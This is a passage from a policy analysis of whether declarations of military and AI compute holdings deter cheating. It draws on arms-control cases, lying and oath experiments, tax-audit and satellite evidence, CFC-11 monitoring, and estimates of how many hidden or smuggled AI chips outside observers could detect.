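Suppose that 10 out of 100 declarations are false and others eventually expose four of them. A liar's chance of exposure is then 40%. If 50 are false and others still expose only four, the chance is 8%. A historian would find the same four liars in both cases. With the payoff model's numbers, a chance of exposure above one in six deters a liar, so declarations would prevent cheating in the first case but not in the second.

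Syria's declaration was nearly counted as a success, since governments with good intelligence had judged it "pretty accurate". Inspectors found many of the gaps, but the clearest evidence that Syria still had chemical weapons came from attacks, and most of the hidden sites were opened only after a revolution. If Assad had kept his remaining sarin unused and stayed in power, other countries might still be debating whether the gaps were clerical errors. Delays in discovery also bias the comparison. A lie told in 2020 may not be exposed until the 2030s, so recent declarations will look more honest than they are.

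Some of the missing cases would count against the skeptics. A state that considered cheating but decided it was too risky also leaves no trace, and accurate declarations rarely become case studies. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be skewed because every case in it involves a violation, though they add that arms control agreements nobody has violated are rare. The best remedy is to take measurements that detect violations whether or not anyone suspects them, as scientists can for some ozone-depleting gases.

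The cases are better evidence about penalties, because only exposed lies can be punished, which makes the undiscovered ones irrelevant. But states that expected severe punishment may have chosen not to lie, in which case the known liars are mostly those that expected light punishment. There are also too few countries, each with its own allies, enemies and wars, to separate the effect of a declaration from everything else.

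| Case | What the state claimed | What contradicted it | How long it took | Did others accept that it was a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | About 100 grams of plutonium from one operation | Dating and isotope analysis of samples | Two months | Yes, but for refusing inspections | A crisis, then a deal offering reactors and fuel oil |
| Syria, 2013 | A full list of its chemical weapons | Inspectors' findings, chemical attacks, then hidden munitions | Under a year for the first gaps, over 12 years for the munitions | Yes, by a majority vote in 2021 | Loss of voting rights until 2026 |
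| Iran, up to 2025 | No nuclear material beyond what it had declared | Uranium particles at unlisted sites | About two decades after the activity | Yes, by 19 votes to 3 | An attack the next day, planned months earlier |
| Russia under New START, 2020–2023 | Warhead numbers below 1,550 | Nothing conclusive | Not applicable | The United States found a breach over inspections, not warhead numbers | Russia suspended participation, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
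| Israel, 1986 | Nothing definite | Vanunu's photographs and testimony, which showed an arsenal but refuted no declaration | Not applicable | No, since it had not joined the NPT | Almost nothing, apart from Norway's demand over heavy water |

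## Experiments and statistics on lying about specific facts

Experimenters know whether each statement their subjects make is true, so they can count lies that the other players missed, whereas historians can count only the false declarations that somebody exposed. Tax auditors and satellite analysts can do something similar, though less perfectly, with real tax returns and government claims. Supporters of declarations tend to believe that it is harder to lie with a specific claim than with a vague one, and that people are honest when someone can check. The results give much stronger evidence for the second belief than for the first.

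### When people have to be precise

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested what people do when they would rather be vague but have to be precise. At Tilburg University, 96 people, mostly economics and business students, played a game in pairs. Both players could put money into a joint project, but only one, the leader, knew whether its value was 0, 0.75 or 1.5. The leader decided first whether to contribute. The follower then saw this choice and, in some sessions, a message about the value.

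When the value is 0, neither player should contribute, and when it is 1.5, both should. At 0.75, both players get 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does, but a follower who holds back while the leader contributes gets 100 and leaves the leader with 30. A selfish follower who knows the value is 0.75 will therefore hold back. The leader has a reason to claim it is 1.5, because a selfish follower who believes that will contribute.

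A third of the players could send no messages. Another third had to name one value, and the rest could also name several values or send a blank message. Everyone played 21 rounds. When the value was really 0.75, the leaders sent these messages:

| Message | Leaders who had to be precise | Leaders who could be vague |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
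| Several values, or a blank | Not allowed | 40% |

Leaders revealed the exact value equally often under both rules, but those who hid it lied more often when they had to be precise.

A supporter of declarations could accept this result and still favor them, because the game had no penalty for a leader who lied. Players could see the true values and messages from their earlier rounds, so they learned when they had been lied to, but not by whom. Leaders were deterred only by a dislike of lying, one of Kartik's three deterrents, and it was too weak to stop most of them.

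Vague messages also worked, although by Grossman's reasoning followers should have treated a blank message as bad news. When a leader contributed and sent a blank message, the value was 0.75 in 63% of cases, yet followers contributed 79% of the time, almost as often as when the leader named 1.5. Followers whose leaders had to be precise paid much more attention to the message, contributing 84% of the time after hearing 1.5 and 33% after hearing 0.75. People evidently don't automatically infer bad news from silence, though intelligence analysts are presumably more suspicious of it than students are.

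Precise claims were less believable when leaders had to make them. Among leaders who contributed and named 1.5, 79% were telling the truth when they could have been vague, but only 64% when they had to be precise. Similarly, a state that volunteers an exact list may deserve more trust than one that signs the same list under pressure.

In two experiments reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), people were more reluctant to lie with numbers than with words. In the first, 500 people online sent messages to another 500 about the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Half of the senders wrote one message with a number and one with a phrase such as "it is probable", then chose which they would rather send. When they were paid for the receiver guessing accurately, 14% preferred the phrase. When they were paid to push the guess up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage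 points. In the second experiment, academic researchers described study results to government policymakers, and the share preferring the phrase rose by 29 points.

When senders in the first experiment were paid to persuade, they were still fairly honest about the numbers. About three-quarters of the figures they wrote were exaggerated by no more than 3 percentage points. The average exaggeration was around 10 points, though, so the other quarter must have been heavily exaggerated.

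The remaining senders chose between a number and a ten-point range, and incentives to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Words therefore seem to appeal to senders largely because they are imprecise. According to research reviewed in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), forecasters who use vague phrases also keep more of their credibility when they turn out to be wrong. An exaflop total with no stated number format protects whoever declares it in much the same way.

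The two sets of results may differ because of who the lie hurts. In the Tilburg game, a leader who exaggerated and contributed could leave both players with 90 points instead of 40, so the lie was easy to excuse. In the experiments by Thaler and colleagues, the receiver lost money when misled. A state hiding chips from its rivals is closer to the second case. But the senders in those experiments were playing for small sums, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake may be more willing to declare a false figure.

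### Promises on television

The stakes were higher on *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose final two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, both got nothing. The two talked before choosing, and nearly every contestant tried to convince the other that they would split.

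Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder studied these conversations in *Malleable Lies* (2019). They expected contestants who planned to steal to prefer statements they could later defend as true. "I will split" leaves no way out. "I came here to split" does, because the contestant may have had a change of heart, and so does "I will split if you split". An earlier version, a chapter by Turmunkh (2017), in *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, covers 564 contestants in 282 episodes:

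- Of those who made a plain promise such as "I will split", 66% did.
- Of those who made the most evasive kind of statement, such as "I think we should split", 48% did.
- Of those who gave no such signal at all, 32% did.

These groups overlap because some contestants made several kinds of statement. After controlling for contestants' other statements and backgrounds, a plain promise was associated with a 22-percentage-point higher chance of splitting, while conditional statements did not predict splitting. Evasiveness was an imperfect guide to who would steal. Contestants who said that stealing was not in their nature promised nothing, but they were about as likely to split as those who made a plain promise. Those who said "you can trust me" were no more likely to split than other contestants.

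Contestants chose their own words, so the figures do not show that making a plain promise caused anyone to keep it. People who already meant to split may have been more likely to speak plainly. A third of those who said "I will split" stole the money anyway. They knew that their opponent and the television audience would find out within minutes, but the only penalty was embarrassment.

If every state has to sign the same text, a state's choice of words can't reveal anything. There is some evidence, though, that a compulsory promise can change behavior. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) ran an online game in which five players moved in turn and gained only if they kept up a chain of cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially when the rules required players to make promises, even though breaking a promise carried no penalty.

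The subject of a promise may also affect how often people lie. *Lying about what you know or about what you do?*, a follow-up to the Tilburg game, found that players lied less often about their own contribution than about a value only they knew. A declaration that there are no other chips is a claim about a fact. Adding a promise to report every new chip would make it partly a claim about conduct, which officials might find slightly harder to lie about.

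A bargaining experiment by Kriss and colleagues (2013) suggests the opposite. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* reports that people who knew something their opponent did not were more deceptive in explicit statements than in implicit communication, especially when the stakes were large. The effect reversed when they could add a promise that the statement was true.

### Oaths of honesty

A head of government who signs a declaration would normally also affirm that it is correct and complete. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether such affirmations make people more honest. Forty-four researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. Then 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax, some after taking one of the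 oaths and others without taking any.

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no significant difference. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary* reports that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though experts did somewhat better. Treaty drafters choosing an oath would therefore be guessing. *PNAS* retracted the best-known earlier study in this field, a 2012 paper on signing at the top of a form. UnHerd called its mileage data "very obviously made up".

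Even halving the amount of lying would do little for an AI agreement if the people who stopped lying were those with the least to hide. An oath also works only on the conscience of the person who takes it, and that person may not be the one who left a site off the register. Requiring each data center's operator to swear one would partly solve that problem with little effort.

### What outside records do

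On a tax return, the taxpayer enters an exact amount for a particular year and can face a penalty if it is false. Tax evasion is still common in some places, so specificity and liability are not enough to make people honest.

In an experiment with Denmark's tax authority, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*) took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly selected half for thorough audits. They found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The working-paper version put the two rates at 0.3% and 37%, respectively.

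Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that Danes hid only about 2% of their income overall. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes this low overall rate more to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, than to moral reluctance to cheat.

The comparison between the two kinds of income cannot rule out that people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, are less honest to begin with. In the experiment's second stage, the following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit raised it more. Taxpayers audited the year before also reported more. Because both audits and letters were assigned at random, differences in character cannot explain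 these results. The 37% is probably an underestimate, since even a thorough auditor will miss some cash.

The sites listed in a declaration of AI compute are like a salary that the tax office can compare with the employer's report. The claim that there are no other chips is like self-reported income until someone has independent records of chip sales or data centers. The Danish evidence suggests that precise wording and a signature would not be enough to make that claim reliable.

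### From taxpayers to governments

The findings on oaths and promises probably apply least well to states, because they depend largely on people feeling uncomfortable when they lie. An official who hides chips from a foreign rival may feel patriotic instead, and can share the responsibility with a whole ministry. The effect of outside records should carry over much better, because it depends mainly on people weighing the risk of getting caught, and governments weigh that risk too.

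The Danish tax office also has powers that no treaty body would have over the United States or China. It can demand bank records and collect a fine without first persuading other taxpayers to agree. A treaty body could use records from outside sources too, but it could not impose penalties as easily, so states would probably respond less strongly than taxpayers did. However, many people have to keep a state's secret, which makes a state more vulnerable to exposure than a plumber paid in cash.

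Economic statistics offer a more direct test, because governments report them and face no fines for false figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. Places become brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot easily fake the light. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

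The same increase in night-time light went with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. After ten years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 22% would appear to have grown by 31%.

The pattern of exaggeration resembles the Danish one. In an interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, for which nobody else has the numbers, but not figures that outsiders can validate, such as international trade, which the other country also records. In an earlier draft, Martinez (2017) found a wider gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate, for example before elections and in years of low growth.

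The estimate holds only if light and output are related in the same way in both kinds of country. Differences in economic structure, electrification or the competence of statistics offices could produce a gap without any lying. Martinez tested for these differences and found that they did not explain the gap. However, estimates of manipulation are markedly smaller when the relationship between light and output is allowed to vary from country to country.

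The 35% figure, even if right, is an average over many countries and years. An analyst could not use it to prove that a particular government lied about a particular year, because the link between light and output is too weak. The same would be true of rough outside estimates of countries' AI compute. They could reveal a general tendency to understate long before they could justify accusing one state.

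### A gas that was supposed to be gone

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to end production by 2010 except for a few minor uses. Governments reported that production had practically stopped. But monitoring stations around the world measure the gas directly, and after 2012 its concentration began to fall more slowly than expected.

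Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making more. Montzka and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. They concluded that faster leakage was unlikely to explain so large a rise and that unreported production was probably to blame. The measurements pointed to eastern Asia. Soon afterward, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas.

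A year later, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest, partly because large regions of the world have no suitable station nearby. China's government stepped up inspections and prosecuted illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues (2021) reported that global emissions then fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the increase.

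This is probably the best example of a specific claim working as its supporters hope. Because governments had reported almost no production, any sizable new source had to be a violation, and nobody needed to suspect China in advance or reveal a spy to establish that. If each country had still had a legal quota of a few thousand tonnes, the same measurements would have led to an argument about who had exceeded it.

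The gas was in some ways easier to monitor than AI chips. It mixes through the atmosphere and lasts for decades, so scientists could measure the world's total without entering any country. Hidden chips leave no physical trace that spreads around the world, so outsiders have to piece together less direct records. China also had little reason to defend the violation. The producers were apparently private firms saving money on foam, and a government can crack down on such firms without losing anything it values. A government would be much less willing to close a secret data center that its own army had ordered.

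Even under these conditions, about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first published warning, and another year passed before emissions fell. Scientists expect the extra gas to delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly if the emissions do not return, so the treaty could still meet its goal despite the wait.

### Do voters punish a broken commitment?

China faced embarrassment and diplomatic pressure over CFC-11, but no sanctions. If foreign governments punish so lightly, part of the penalty for a false declaration might come from the leader's own public, as in Fearon's model of tied hands.

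*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The outcome was the same, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Many of those who disapproved worried about the country's reputation for keeping its word.

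A 16-point drop in approval would alarm most presidents, but it is easier to avoid than the experiment suggests. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz 2012) found that Americans were much more forgiving of a president who backed down if the president explained that new information had changed the situation. A leader caught with undeclared chips could say that intelligence reports had shown the other side hiding some too.

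Studies of international agreements are closer to the case of a declaration, and their support for the value of declarations is mixed. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) asked Americans about a president who restricted trade, and told some of them that this would break an agreement. People without strong opinions on trade reacted to the broken agreement, while those with strong opinions mostly judged the policy itself. Voters who want their country to win an AI race would presumably care more about having the chips than about declaring them accurately.

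Precision had a clearer benefit in Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013). Wallace varied the wording of a hypothetical treaty against torture and measured American support for using torture. Whether the treaty was formally binding made little difference. Support depended much more on how precise its rules were and whether a third party enforced them. If opinion about AI agreements works similarly, a rule that names a cluster size and an outside body to apply it should be harder for a leader to dismiss at home than a solemn but general pledge.

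All of these respondents reacted to invented situations in which they knew for certain what the leader had done. After a real accusation, they would also hear a denial, and many would believe their own government over a foreign one. Most of the experiments also used American respondents. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, and the state can keep news of an accusation out of the domestic press, so public anger over the same false statement would probably penalize the United States more than China.

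## Measurement: how a false figure for AI compute could come to light

Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that an employer or a bank also reported. Nobody files a matching report on a country's AI chips, but chipmakers publish their revenue, customs offices record imports, and large data centers need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Outsiders have used this evidence to account for much of the world's AI compute. Their ability to catch a false declaration depends on how large the omission is compared with the errors in their estimates.

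### What outsiders can already count

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used public data from the research group Epoch AI to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and had located facilities housing about 15%. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

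These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the total, which implies a total near 20 million. Epoch had forgotten to subtract the chips owned by Oracle, a cloud company, from its "Other" category. This bookkeeping mistake produced about as many unexplained chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think could really be missing.

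Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to owners by dividing estimated sales among buyers, using earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch can therefore estimate how many chips Microsoft bought without knowing which buildings they are in.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, which is the source of the 15% figure. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database, is 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch is therefore much surer of what it has found than of what share of the world's compute that represents.

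Most of these sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. But an outside group can also examine Chinese sites. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, an American site that it puts at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Horinger would therefore have about 78,000. This estimate can't be compared with an official figure for the site because China's ministry publishes only national totals.

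Trade records provide a separate check, because two governments record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data also indicate roughly where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

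### Sizing a data center from above

Epoch finds data centers through news reports, company statements, permits and its earlier research, then buys satellite images of them. Analysts look for external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

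At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They estimated from the number and size of the fans that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the flow of water through the cooling system as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same cooling capacity by the industry's standard formula. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch uses the heat figure to estimate how much power the computing equipment uses, infers the likely type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened, and divides the total power by the power needed per chip.

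Each step can go wrong. When Epoch first analyzed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch calculates that its estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Combining several sources gives better estimates. For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

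Three of the six sources might not exist for a secret site, since its owner would not publish permits, give interviews or announce how many chips it had bought. Epoch's record on American data centers is therefore a best case. An intelligence agency would have better satellites and other sources to make up for the missing information, but the size of that advantage is secret.

### The satellite test

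Finding an unlisted data center is harder than measuring one at a known address. The only open test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses out of four are weak evidence that the program cannot recognize small data centers. A program that could recognize half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test also does not show that 10 megawatts is the smallest size anyone could detect. They do have physical reasons to expect a change at around that size, because smaller data centers use the same kind of cooling equipment as many ordinary commercial buildings.

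There are also far more small sites to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those figures cover only sites already identified as data centers. False alarms would also be a problem in a nationwide search. If a program examined 500,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 500 buildings.

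Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and enough for a prohibited training run in about a day. Satellites would therefore be good at enforcing a rule about very large data centers but of little use against the smallest clusters that the draft covers. Because the satellite detection limit is a limit on power, the amount of computing that could go undetected grows as each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, 10 megawatts of computing equipment already amounts to more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

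### How much could escape

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, and they describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. So the invented state could conceivably have a 41st site, larger than its average declared site of 30,000, without the other parties finding it from above.

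The problem is worst on the day of the first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can make frontier AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If an agreement could track every new chip from the factory, a cheater would have only the chips it had hidden before signing. Those chips would lose value over time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales estimates assumes that Nvidia's chips typically last between three and six years. But a cheater that needed only one training run could finish it long before then.

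In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, estimated that China could divert and hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before an agreement and acted competently. This 80% range assumes competent American enforcement of the project's proposed policies. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. In the project's scenario the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

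The estimate covers what China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might well suspect a diversion of 1%. The forecasters expect a secret project to make slow progress, because even 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be only 0.25% of the 200 million in the scenario. If they are right, the gain from cheating, B in the payoff model, depends on how much compute others are still using. An agreement that shut down most of the world's AI compute would make the same hidden chips much more valuable.

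Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much compute has already escaped official records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which it puts at roughly 3% of the world's stock. That is more than double the top of the AI Futures Project's range, but the two figures measure different things. Smugglers were evading American export controls, with no agreement in force and no special effort to track chips. Selling the chips inside China was legal, and many sellers advertised openly, so reporters could call them.

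Epoch combined two estimates. The first used public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and had a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each seemed to sell, and came to about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are very wide, and the dealer-based one reaches 2.3 million.

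The allegations come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch had to assume what share of smuggling becomes public. It used a median of 25% and a 90% range from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the top as 60%), guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known cases of 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% of smuggling becomes public and 3 million if 10% does, before any adjustment for allegations that are false or chips that never reached China.

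Nobody has measured the chance that hidden AI compute comes to light, and the evidence from the historical cases has the same gap. The best available guess is based on cases of tax evasion and fraud. Epoch's range for the chance of discovery includes values on both sides of one in six, the break-even point in the payoff model, so it doesn't show whether a declaration would deter.

### Checking the invented declaration

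The hypothetical state declared 1.2 million H100-equivalents at 40 sites, while sales and factory records suggested 1.4 million. An inspector would want to know whether the difference of 200,000 is evidence of a false declaration.

Chip sales alone would not show that a declared figure of 1.2 million is false when the outside estimate is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about 1.5 times in either direction, which here runs from 930,000 to 2.1 million. The declared figure would fall below the range only if the central estimate exceeded 1.8 million. A state with 1.8 million could therefore leave out 600,000, a third of its total, and outsiders would have only an even chance of noticing, because their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. For outsiders to have a 95% chance of noticing, the state would have to own 2.7 million and hide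 more than half.

Epoch's estimates have sometimes been more accurate than its stated ranges suggest. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of its newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model, based on Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices, gave estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low. If outsiders could estimate the invented state's chips to within 15%, an omission of 180,000 would put the declaration on the edge of the range, and the gap of 200,000 would look suspicious.

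But estimating one company's worldwide sales is easier than estimating how many chips one country has. For China, Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million, more than the total in the invented declaration.

A gap can also have an innocent explanation. Sellers usually record a sale when they deliver the hardware, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the invented state's stock grew at that rate, it would have had 1.2 million two months before it had 1.4 million. An honest state could therefore produce the entire gap by leaving out chips it had not yet installed.

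A difference in units could add a further error. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by operations on 16-bit numbers, whereas Epoch uses 8-bit numbers. This makes little difference for most chips. But if a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed. Such a chip counts for half as much in Epoch's figures as in the declaration, so a state with many of them would seem to have declared chips that it didn't own.

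Electricity use is a weak check on the total. At the four largest American sites for which Epoch gives both the power capacity for computing and the number of H100-equivalents, capacity is about 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, depending mostly on the type of chip. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50%, and data centers draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. Together, these figures imply that 1.2 million H100-equivalents could consume an average of 0.7 to 1.8 gigawatts, nearly the same range as the 0.8 to 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 million. A register that named the type of chip at each site, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove much of this uncertainty.

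Cooling equipment is more useful, at least for the listed sites. If a site has 30,000 declared H100-equivalents, an estimate above 42,000 would be outside Epoch's usual error of 1.4 times. One such result proves little, since an honest state with 40 sites should expect about four estimates to be that much too high by chance. But across all 40 sites, overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel. If the errors were independent and the sites were of equal size, the error in the total would shrink to about 7%, and about 80,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at the listed sites would start to be detectable. A shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about which chips the country uses, would not cancel. Cooling equipment also shows only how many chips a site could hold, which may be more than it has if the owner left room to expand.

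Neither of those checks covers the rest of the country, where satellite images are the main resource. The missing 200,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 160 to 250 megawatts of power for computing. A single site that large would be at least 16 times the size at which Clymer's program recognized every data center. If a careful search finds nothing on that scale, the chips are in smaller groups, have been hidden with great effort, or don't exist.

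| Evidence | Error | Omission that would begin to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, with Epoch's usual range | 1.5 times either way | About 600,000 in the whole country |
| Chip sales, if outsiders could match the Blackwell result | 15% | About 180,000 in the whole country |
| Cooling equipment at one listed site | 1.4 times either way, 80% of the time | About 12,000 at a site with 30,000 declared |
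| Cooling equipment at all 40 listed sites | About 7%, if the errors are independent | About 80,000 across those sites |
| Satellite images of everywhere else | No misses above 10 megawatts in one open test, without concealment | A single site of about 10,000 |

The smallest omissions in the table are at individual sites. An analyst who has only totals could miss a third of a country's chips, and the accused state can dispute every assumption about prices, delivery dates and number formats. An unlisted data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is equal to less than 1% of the declared total, but a photograph of it is much harder to explain away. This is a good reason to ask for addresses as well as a total. Estimates of the total are still worth making, because inspectors who find a large unexplained gap will know to keep searching.

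### Slower routes to exposure

Most of the secrets in the historical cases came out through insiders such as Mordechai Vanunu and Hussein Kamel, through stolen documents, or after a change of government.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in the world. Thousands of people knew about it for most of two decades. Western governments had suspicions for years, but they learned its real extent only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

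The chance that at least one insider will talk depends partly on how many insiders there are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret data center has a 0.1% chance each year of telling a foreign government. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 63%. With 20, it is under 10%. The 0.1% is invented, and the real chance would be very different for a contented officer than for a dismissed engineer. Small sites would still be harder to discover this way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to leave fewer traces of every kind, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

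In one respect, smuggled AI chips are harder to keep secret than a homegrown weapon. A state that smuggles them in depends on sellers, shippers and front companies in other countries, where police can question people and seize records. In the largest smuggling case so far, American prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on toward China. Catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, which is why, as Epoch notes, smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept.

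This kind of exposure depends heavily on a few large cases. By Epoch's count, the Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations of diversion. Another 111,000 come from press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers. The allegations are largely unproven, and Epoch considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Without these two cases, public evidence would have covered only about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a reasonable observer might have concluded that smuggling was a minor problem.

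Prosecutions would expose some states much more easily than others. They can't reach chips that China makes at home, which made up about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of what was in the country. China also couldn't easily prosecute an American company that helped the US government hide a data center. American secrets would be more likely to come out through journalists, permits or disgruntled employees.

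Nearly all of these routes are slow, so they would seldom interrupt a secret training run that is over within months.

### Knowing and proving

An intelligence agency that finds a hidden data center might not reveal it, to avoid showing other governments the evidence.

Governments often know about violations of international rules but keep quiet, because revealing the evidence would also reveal how they got it. The violator could then find the informant or close the leak, and the government would no longer see what the violator did next. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. They argue that governments share more intelligence when an international body can receive it and keep it confidential.

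Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows how long the dilemma can last. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been building it in secret. American officials said they had known about the site for years. They went public only after Iran had sent the IAEA a brief letter about the plant, apparently because Iran had realized that foreign governments knew. Even then, Iran maintained that it had broken no rule because it had to report a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, but the IAEA disagreed.

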